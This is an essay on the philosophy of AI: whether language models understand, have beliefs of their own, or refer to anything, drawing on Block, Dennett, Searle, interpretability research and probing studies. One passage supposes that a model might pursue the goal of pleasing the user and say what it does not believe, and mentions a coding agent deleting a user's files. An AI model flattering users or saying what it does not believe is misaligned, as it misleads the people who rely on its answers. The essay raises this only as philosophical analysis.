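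Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that one can define what makes a reply sensible. On the improved view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Block says "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or playing dumb may have the capacity to reply sensibly without ever doing so. The view is hard to fault because, although a good actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, it is not clear how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

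It could do so with a very long list. Block imagines a team of programmers who consider every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. The number of typable sentences is finite, so the number of strings is finite too. The team keeps only the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

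1. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
2. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
3. The machine goes on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything anyone might type, so it meets the improved definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for the same conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man will play well against both, but this is no evidence that he is any good at chess.

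The list would be absurdly long. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The tree branches only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, so it has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. At the same pace, the interrogator would say about four sentences in a five-minute test, but the tree would still have (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ branches, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

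Block replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Someone might amend the definition to require that an intelligent system give sensible replies without needing resources that explode in this way. That amendment adds a condition on what goes on inside the system, so it concedes Block's point that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

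Block's argument rules out only one way of producing replies, so an intelligent machine need not work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He says the list-searching machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more about it.

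The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Two possible differences in behaviour are that the machine knows nothing that happened after the programmers finished, and that it falls silent when the hour is over. Block answers that an intelligent castaway would not know the latest news either, and that people also stop talking when they die. A critic may reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. Block accepts this, but he points out that the critic must then distinguish a person's memory from the mechanisms that process language, and so is again talking about what goes on inside.

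### Why a language model is not a lookup table

If Block is right, behaviour does not constitute intelligence, but it may still be very good evidence of it. Nobody could build his machine. Anything that fits into a data centre and replies sensibly to whatever people type must produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. A language model with a trillion weights is far too small to hold a table of even five-minute conversations.

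Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training produces an approximation of how likely each continuation of any text is, rather than a table of ready-made completions. Millière and Buckner add that models do memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective shaped the network but does not describe the methods the network came to use.

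A subtler sceptic grants all this but says that the models only interpolate, so they do well only on tasks that resemble their training examples. Experiments can test this directly for some skills. Millière and Buckner cite one in which researchers trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb forms in new sentences where many words separated the two. This is evidence that they had learned more about subjects and verbs than which words tend to be neighbours. But many kinds of system are possible between Aunt Bertha's list and a mind like hers, and saying where a given system falls in that range requires an account of what understanding is.

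### Understanding as grasping connections

Many philosophers start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig speaks of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Someone who has memorised a tide table can tell you when high water is on Tuesday, but they need to understand tides to tell you what would happen if the moon were further away. James Woodward takes "seeing" and "grasping" to be simply this ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions.

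Chen, Grimm and colleagues apply the same idea to disputes about machines in *Machine understanding* (2026). They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and insist that anyone who claims that a machine understands should specify both. The system may be a trained network alone, the network with its tools, or even the network with a person who writes its prompts. This matters for the Turing tests because the system that passed was GPT-4.5 plus instructions that a human had written. Bergen suspects that the model is worse at working out for itself what it would take to seem human.

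They illustrate their main distinction with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For two seconds this gives ½ × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right, and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the measurements do not. Which has the deeper understanding of falling objects? A scientist who thinks that test performance *constitutes* understanding will choose LOOK-UP. Another may think that performance is only *evidence* of understanding, and will choose EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. The two agree on all the facts about the programs, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

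Chen and colleagues call an account of understanding "model-based" if it defines understanding by what a system has inside, such as representations or algorithms, and "ability-based" if it defines understanding by what the system can do. Both kinds of account can explain what is wrong with LOOK-UP. On a model-based account, it lacks any representation of the general relation between time and distance. On an ability-based account, the problem is that LOOK-UP, unlike EQUATION, cannot answer questions about times that are not in the table.

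Accounts of understanding as an inner structure and as an ability both have difficulties. If an inner structure has no effect on what a system does, it is hard to see how it could amount to understanding. We would hesitate to say that a student understood the law of gravitation if she constantly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that her brain represented the law. An ability covers endlessly many cases, and researchers can test only a few, so they have to guess how far it extends. Examining the system's inner structure can improve that guess, which is a reason to want both behavioural and internal evidence, whichever account is correct.

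### Three tiers of machine understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for connections inside the networks. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each building on the one below.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways a thing can be presented. A text may mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in Japanese. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared in response to all such mentions, and to pictures of the bridge. It reached full strength only for this bridge, so it was more specific than a pattern for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate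 Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model says.

**State-of-the-world understanding** connects such patterns into facts, for instance by linking the pattern for the bridge to the one for San Francisco. Training fixes many of these links permanently, but some networks also track a changing situation, as one that plays the board game Othello appears to do.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The evidence for it comes from circuits, which are parts of a network that together carry out a definite computation. Beckmann and Queloz do not count one common kind of circuit, which completes repetitions, as principled understanding. If "Michael Jordan" has occurred in a text and "Michael" comes up again, this circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. The procedure is general, since it works equally well on random strings, but it does not unify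 any body of facts. Their main example of principled understanding is a circuit for a special kind of arithmetic.

### From memorised sums to a circuit

In modular addition, numbers go round in a circle, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues used a circle of 113 numbers instead of 12. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained a small one-layer transformer on some of them, without giving it a rule, and kept others for testing.

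The network soon memorised its training sums, getting them all right but doing badly on unseen ones. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activity and found that it had turned addition into rotation. It computes 55 + 71 in four steps.

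1. **Place the numbers on a circle.** Each number *a* becomes an angle of 360° × *a*/113, so 55 becomes about 175.2° and 71 about 226.2°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle.
2. **Add the angles.** The network combines the cosines and sines according to the school formulas
   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
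   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
   The total is 401.4°, which is the same position as 41.4°, and 41.4° is the angle for 13. Going past the top of the circle has done the work of subtracting 113.
3. **Score every possible answer.** For each candidate *c*, the network in effect turns back from the total by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine:
   score(*c*) = cos(360° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)
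   The right answer leads back to an angle of zero, where the cosine has its highest value, 1.
4. **Repeat on other circles and add the scores.** On the first circle the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore does the same calculation at five different frequencies, that is, on circles where each number turns the point some multiple of the usual distance.

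To see how the last step helps, suppose that one of the other circles turns the point twenty times as far. On that circle, the wrong answer 14 scores only 0.44. Another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.998 there but only 0.59 on the first circle. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer, 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. The answer 19 would still get 1.87 with only these two circles, so using more circles helps.

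At different points in training, the researchers also switched off the circuit to measure how well the memorised answers did alone, and switched off everything else to measure the circuit. They found that the network first memorised answers, then gradually built the circuit while still keeping them, and finally removed them. The removal happened because training included a penalty on large weights, and keeping a store of separate answers increased that penalty. Accuracy jumped only in this last phase, when the circuit was already complete.

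This is Block's contrast on a small scale. The network got its training sums right first by recalling the answers and later by computing them. A test using only those sums would have missed the difference. A test on new sums revealed it, but late. Only inspecting the network showed that what looked like a sudden insight had developed over thousands of steps.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network's circuit for modular addition meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on true mathematical relations, brings thousands of facts under one principle, and handles new cases. One objection is that a pocket calculator also applies a general procedure to sums that nobody stored in it, and few people would say it understands anything. Unlike the calculator, the network found its procedure from examples. But it does poorly by Woodward's standard,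 because it cannot work out what 55 + 71 would be if the circle had 114 numbers. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallised", because the circuit stays fixed once training ends, and contrast it with the "fluid" kind, which involves finding a new principle on the spot. The case does show that a network trained only on examples can move from recall to a rule.

Large language models rarely rely on a single circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several rough methods in parallel. One estimates that the answer is around 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they yield 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from pure recall to shallow shortcuts to real principles, with little central control over which one determines the output. They cite an experiment in which removing one group of weights damaged word-for-word recitation but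 left logical reasoning largely intact. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice when a shortcut fails and look for the principle. So we cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether a model used something like understanding or a much simpler process.

### Success and brittleness

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner explain that a model may do well on a test without having the relevant capacity, because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data, or because some superficial cue happens to go with the right answers. It may also have the capacity but do badly for unrelated reasons, just as someone who knows the way home may take a wrong turn when tired. The best way to tell whether a model has the capacity is to test it on new problems and controlled variations,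 and to examine its inner mechanism where possible.

In much of the older evidence against understanding, a model performed well until the task changed slightly. A network trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. In 2025 researchers reported that models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. They accepted that all apples are fruits because all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, but rejected an equally valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions. The models contained a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to the content, outweighed it. The puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, and for years language models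 did much worse on them than people did. These results still illustrate how performance can mislead, but they concern earlier systems and do not show what models can do now.

But some successes are hard to explain as recall. Lin describes systems that pair a language model with a program that checks or scores what the model proposes. One, FunSearch, discovered new mathematical constructions. Another, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search. Researchers applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in several others it found a better one.

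This is much better evidence than a Turing test, because the improved solutions were not available to copy and whether one solution beats another does not depend on a judge's impression. But the competence belongs to the whole system. Lin attributes the novelty to search guided by an explicit evaluator, not to the model alone, and adds that the strategy is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Such a success is therefore little evidence of how the same model would do on a task that no program can score.

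A high exam score can be weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. Chen and colleagues discuss GPT-4, an earlier-generation model that scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. In a law student, a high score is good evidence of legal understanding because it usually goes with relevant knowledge, some experience and an ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people.

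A disappointing result can mislead too. Lin cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Both trials used the same model, so the first result understated what it could contribute.

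### Whether any ability could settle the matter

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that any machine understands anything. On this view, abilities and circuits are at most signs of understanding or conditions for it. In the framework of Chen and colleagues, the sceptic adds a further requirement to the model-based or ability-based account.

Whether a system understands something may depend on its history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., then understanding depends on past contact, and no test of the system's present abilities or inner workings could show which of the two women it understands.

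Alternatively, understanding may require experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, she means that the girl has yet to feel something, not that she doesn't know the word. Chen and colleagues point out that even here the feeling might only be a cause of understanding. Perhaps one has to experience love to form the right inner model of it, but the understanding consists of that model.

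As a compromise, Lin proposes that current models have a good deal of "functional" understanding, meaning that they can use information appropriately across many tasks, but lack humans' embodied and experiential understanding. This is a fair description, but it will not end the argument, because a sceptic will say that functional understanding is not really understanding, and a defender of the ability-based account will ask what is missing.

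Better performance cannot refute this sceptic any more than it could refute Searle, but it changes what the sceptic has to argue. When models failed at simple variations of familiar tasks, a sceptic could say they lacked even the abilities that go with understanding. As such failures become rarer, the sceptic's case depends more on the further requirement, and the sceptic has to say what it is and why it matters for understanding the subject in question. A requirement of experience is quite plausible for love or grief but much less so for modular addition, because it is hard to think of a feeling that everyone would need in order to understand that 55 + 71 equals 13 modulo 113. A sceptic can still object that nothing in the network is about numbers, though this objection concerns content rather than ability.

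## Whether a machine's beliefs are its own

Researchers who examined the network that learned to add on a circle say it has states that stand for numbers. A sceptic may answer that these states are about numbers only because people read them that way, just as the ink of a weather forecast is about rain only because people read it. If the same is true of everything inside a machine, then no machine has beliefs of its own, and people call some of its states beliefs only because it is convenient.

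### Borrowed meaning

Searle compared three sentences in 1992, in a passage that Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss in *Going Whole Hog*. "I am thirsty" reports a real state of the speaker, which involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn only resembles something that wants water. The third sentence says that the French words *j'ai grand soif* mean "I am very thirsty", which is literally true, but only because French speakers use the words that way. A critic of chatbots can compare their apparent wishes to the lawn's thirst and their sentences to the French words.

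In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland raised the worry that a computer's symbols, like smoke signals and writing, may mean only what we say they mean. He had suggested in a 1979 essay that computers might lack the ability to care. They "don't give a damn", he wrote. People follow a story partly because they care how lives turn out, including their own, whereas nothing matters to a computer.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) applies the distinction to language models. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is only faulty, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, partly because their training rewards them for capturing statistical patterns in text and not for grasping truth. That reason is weak, because what training rewards does not settle what the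 trained network's states are about. Keshet also requires that an intrinsically intentional state have meaning *for* its subject. This is a stronger requirement than being about something without anyone interpreting it, and a state might meet only the weaker one.

### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett denies that people's beliefs are any more their own than a machine's. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he describes a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and it releases a drink. If a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, that is an error, because its makers built it to detect quarters.

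Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboa coins put it into state Q just as well as American quarters do, and its new owner chose it for that reason. Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, so it would be an error if an American quarter caused it, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The only facts relevant to when Q's meaning changed are about what people were using the machine for, and these may not determine a particular day.

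Most people would accept that no deeper fact settles what a drinks machine's states mean, and Dennett thinks the same is true of our thoughts. Imagine that someone moves Jones in his sleep to a planet of "schmorses", animals that look exactly like horses but are not. When he first sees one and thinks "a horse", he is wrong. After he has lived there for many years, it becomes reasonable to say that his thoughts of this type are about schmorses, and are right. Believers in original intentionality disagree with Dennett because they expect some deeper fact about Jones to settle what he means at each moment.

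In Dennett's other story, a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to sleep in a capsule until then, and she builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy and avoid dangers that she cannot foresee, so she gives it the ability to make its own plans. It may come to bargain with other robots, or pursue goals she never thought of. Searle would say that its states are about storms and power supplies only in a derived sense. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because someone built it to serve her ends, ours is derived too, from natural selection, which has no mind.

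One can resist this conclusion because derived intentionality, as Searle understands it, depends on someone using or interpreting a thing. Natural selection explains how Ann came to have states about rain, but it does not interpret them, so her intentionality can have a source outside her without being derived in that sense. The same argument can be made for the robot, whose states still steer it around storms while its owner sleeps and nobody interprets them. The story is therefore better evidence that an artefact could have original intentionality than that people lack it.

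Cappelen and Dever use a similar argument on behalf of ChatGPT. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned the words from physicists, and her perceptual beliefs owe their content to the evolution of her senses. They see no reason why content from outside should be good enough for Alex but not for a language model. Searle had said that by "intrinsic" he meant the real thing, as opposed to as-if cases and to "sentences, pictures, etc.", and not independence from the outside world. Cappelen and Dever reply that this does not explain why a model's states should fall under the "etc." while ours do not.

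Whether a machine's beliefs are its own may depend on which part of the system is in question. The sentence "It is raining" on a screen is English, and it gets its meaning from English speakers, whatever produced it. The activity inside the network is not a sign that any community uses. Training shaped that activity long before anyone tried to interpret it, so if it has content, the content probably does not come from its interpreters.

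### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Dennett needs an account of belief that doesn't rely on original intentionality, and he bases it on prediction. One can predict what a chess computer will do in three ways. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe about the position and what it wants, and expects the move that best serves its wants given its beliefs. Against a good program, only the third method is practical. For Dennett, something is a believer if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them.

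On such a view, an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together. If Ann takes an umbrella, she may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that it is sunny and want some shade. One action fits both pairs, and only a longer record of what she does can favour one of them.

The obvious objection is that this kind of view ascribes belief too readily. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, so we could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. The computer scientist John McCarthy said that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs. Searle replied in 1980 that a theory of mind has failed if it cannot distinguish minds from thermostats. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* raises the related objection that this kind of view ascribes too many mental states to current systems.

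Dennett accepts that there is no sharp boundary between a thermostat and a system that clearly has beliefs, but he has two replies to the objection that his view credits thermostats with beliefs. First, the intentional stance gains us almost nothing there, since describing a metal strip that bends as it cools predicts just as much. Second, the supposed belief is hardly about anything in particular, since the same device could control a water tank if it were connected to different equipment. If we give it more senses and more things to do, fewer interpretations will fit, until it makes sense to say that it is tracking the temperature of a particular room.

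One difficulty for the first reply is that a sufficiently powerful Martian could predict Ann from physics alone and would have no practical need to mention her beliefs. Dennett answers that the Martian would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could place the same order in countless physical ways, and only someone who knows what the broker wants can see what those ways have in common. Philosophers still dispute whether such patterns are enough to make something a believer. Block's lookup-table machine, which finds all its replies in a list, would show the pattern of an intelligent speaker without being intelligent.

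### From a correct answer to a belief

Cappelen and Dever give a different argument for attributing beliefs to chatbots. They reject functionalism as a premise and treat behaviour as strong evidence of belief rather than as what constitutes it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does not clear him. Similarly, they think the mere possibility of Block's machine does not defeat the case for attributing minds to chatbots.

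1. ChatGPT understands the question and answers that Paris is the capital.
2. Whatever understands English questions knows what the words mean, and whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
3. Whatever knows something believes it.
4. To answer is to act, whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
5. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

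They treat the links in steps 2 to 4 as reasonable inferences, not as laws without exceptions. They object that if Claude answered a question about Spain but doesn't know the answer, its record of correct answers looks like a fluke. But such a record need not be a fluke, since a railway timetable is reliable for good reasons and knows nothing. Others reason in the opposite direction. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that because models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires, their outputs have no literal meaning. The argument from step 1 therefore depends heavily on whether that step is true in the full sense of "answer", in which answering is something an agent does.

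Cappelen and Dever defend step 1 by saying that people are excellent at detecting minds. We almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for an object, and they would put our success rate at well over 99%. Chatbot users constantly say that chatbots understand and answer them, which Cappelen and Dever take as a vast amount of evidence that chatbots do. They say the early chatbot ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. One company vice-president who unknowingly typed to it found the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

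They suspect that this claim about detection is the most controversial premise in their defence, and it is also the weakest. Our record comes mainly from people, animals and household objects. Among these, only things with minds could hold a conversation. A network trained on human writing will tend to produce the signs of a mind whether or not it has one. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

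P(fluent answers | mind) / P(fluent answers | no mind)

Suppose 99% of things with minds could answer fluently. If only one mindless thing in a thousand could do so, a fluent answer multiplies the odds of a mind by 990. If half of all mindless systems trained on human text could, it multiplies them by about 2. These figures are invented, but they show how a test with an excellent record can become nearly useless once many mindless systems can pass it.

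Cappelen and Dever concede that if we detected minds by first recognising people, we could not expect to be reliable where one is present without the other, but they doubt that we detect minds this way. Yet fluent speech raises the same problem, even for someone who ignores bodies. And some interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment took even ELIZA for the human. They may have been guessing, but the result does not fit well with the idea that we detect minds almost perfectly.

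What people say about chatbots may not express a considered judgment either. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes "ironic" attributions, like those we make to film characters, from ones people would sincerely stand by, and notes that many users fall in between. Developers also design chatbots to seem human. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) says that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be.

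### Stable goals and played parts

An interpretationist can ask whether beliefs and desires best explain a model's behaviour over time, without having to trust our immediate impressions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take this approach to a puzzle about how models can introduce new names. On this view, a model has intentions if ascribing them to it gives the most workable explanation of what it does.

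In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test the idea more widely. They first consider the objection that a text generator cannot act. Some models control robotic limbs, and one picked a bag of crisps off a counter on request. Much human action now consists of typing anyway, and a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. They also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the recipient. Coding agents provide richer evidence. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is an error in a certain file and wants to fix it.

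Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence inconclusive. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions, it normally starts each session afresh, and several stages of training pull its behaviour in different directions. The first point seems the least serious, because an employee also gets tasks from someone else and may really want to finish them. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as means to one set of goals. One possible response is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. That may be true in some cases, but if every inconsistency counts as a lie, no behaviour could be evidence against the proposed beliefs.

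In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues draw a different conclusion from the instability in what chatbots say. They suggest that a chatbot plays characters. When it says "I think so", we can treat the remark like a line in a play and ask what such a character would say, without concluding that the network thinks anything. This explains why the same model can argue like a flat-earther at one time and like a geographer at another.

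Shevlin objects that playing a role usually presupposes an actor. Someone who plays Hamlet has beliefs about the stage and the script, so a model that truly played a part would seem to need beliefs of its own. Shanahan's supporters can answer that "role play" is only a comparison, and that there is a network behind the character, not an actor. But then the comparison cannot by itself show that the character has no beliefs. Hamlet never does anything outside the play, whereas a character who works as a coding agent can delete a user's files. If the character's supposed goals predict which files it will delete, an interpretationist has the same reason to take those goals seriously as they would anyone else's.

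Shevlin proposes treating models as "minimal cognitive agents", with belief-like states that vary by degree and along several dimensions. This avoids equating a chatbot with either a thermostat or a person, but anyone who adopts it has to say what the dimensions are and how to measure them.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

On a rival view, called representationalism, a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this view may be easier to test on language models than interpretationism, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, though they have to know what to look for.

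Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for counting a model's inner state as a belief. The first is accuracy, meaning that the state should track the truth. The second is coherence, so a model whose inner state marks "Paris is in France" as true should not also mark "Paris is not in France" as true. The third is uniformity, which requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, such as chemistry and geography. Fourth, the model must use the state to guide what it says. A state that met only the first condition might be a by-product of processing the text, with no effect on what the model says.

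Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on.

A result below chance is more revealing than one at chance. Suppose a probe is right about 80% of plain statements, and adding "not" to them doesn't change its output. Because "not" reverses the truth of every statement, the probe will be right about only 20% of the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had detected a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, perhaps that a sentence was simple, affirmative and likely to appear on Wikipedia. Their result shows that the probes failed, but leaves open whether the models had beliefs that a better probe could find.

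In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that the models they studied carried two relevant signals. One separated true statements from false ones whether or not they contained a negation, while the other reversed when a negation was added. A probe trained only on statements without negations mixes the two signals and makes errors on negated statements, but one trained on both kinds can isolate the first signal. This is progress on coherence, but to meet the condition of use, researchers must also show that changing the signal changes the model's output in the way a change of belief would.

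Cappelen and Dever doubt that inspecting a system's inner states can settle the matter. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that sorts inner states into beliefs, desires and intentions by the roles they play, and argues that "ecological" worries undermine the method's tools in standard cases. As the title suggests, researchers also need behavioural evidence.

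Degrees of belief are harder still to measure. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that none of the three usual methods works. One can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also produced by random sampling. One can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. A temperature of T turns each probability *p* into a value proportional to *p*^(1/T). If a model would say "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% at T = 1, it will say "yes" about 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 67% at T = 2. It is implausible that lowering the temperature makes the model more convinced. The third method reads the probabilities of the next token directly. But these are probabilities of words, not of claims, so a model that is certain that Paris is the capital of France may still divide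 its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The capital is".

Given such difficulties, Chalmers (2025) recommends that researchers look for "generalised propositional attitudes" rather than insist on belief in the full human sense. These states relate a system to a proposition somewhat as belief and desire do, but may lack other features of human attitudes. An ideal tool would log them, recording for instance that at a certain step a system had the goal of booking a flight and gave a high probability to rain in Lisbon. Such a log would be useful even to people who disagree about whether the system has a mind. It would still require a theory of what makes an inner state about Lisbon, and a way to decide whose goal the log records.

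### Which thing would have the beliefs

The weights, which store what the model learned in training, are one candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein compare them to beliefs that a person has but isn't currently thinking about. Grace Helton argues that to believe something, one must be able to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it, because a believer ought to revise the belief then, and a person ought to do something only if they can. If she is right, the weights have no beliefs, since they stay fixed while people use the model.

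A single conversation does better on this test. If Ann tells the chatbot that her meeting has moved to Tuesday, the information changes its internal activity and its later answers, at least until the conversation ends. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess with Ann wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model is writing for her brother. This view also removes much of the instability, since inconsistent answers in different sessions would be no stranger than disagreement between two people, though it implies an enormous number of short-lived believers.

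Even one conversation may contain conflicting opinions that are hard to attribute to a single believer. If Ann asks for a dialogue between a doctor who trusts a new drug and one who does not, the same session produces both sets of opinions. An interpretationist can ascribe a belief to each character, or only to the assistant writing the dialogue, depending on which ascription best predicts what comes next. A representationalist would have to find out whether the network has its own view of the drug, represented separately from the two doctors' opinions.

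Shanahan and his colleagues give an example in which the character's thought may not exist. A chatbot offers to think of an object and lets the user guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who plays fairly has one object in mind from the beginning, but here an object need not have been chosen before the final reply. If a model instead writes "hedgehog" in hidden notes at the start and consults them at every question, there is a fact about which object it has chosen. That fact belongs to the conversation, since the same model may have chosen a teapot in another.

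## Whether a machine's words refer to anything

A railway timetable has no beliefs, yet "Bristol" on it refers to Bristol. We can therefore ask whether a chatbot's words refer to anything without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail across a patch of sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone. If the trail had happened to spell "Winston Churchill", those marks would not have referred to him either.

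Putnam then turned Turing's imitation game into a test for reference, and argued that a machine could pass it without referring to anything. His machine chats about apples but has no senses or limbs with which to recognise one or pick one up. Unlike the ant, it has some connection to its apparent subject, because its programmers have seen apples. Putnam thought this connection too weak, since the machine would go on chatting in the same way if every apple disappeared. That reason is not decisive, because if Ann's old school burned down overnight and nobody told her, she would also go on talking about it, and her words would still refer to the school.

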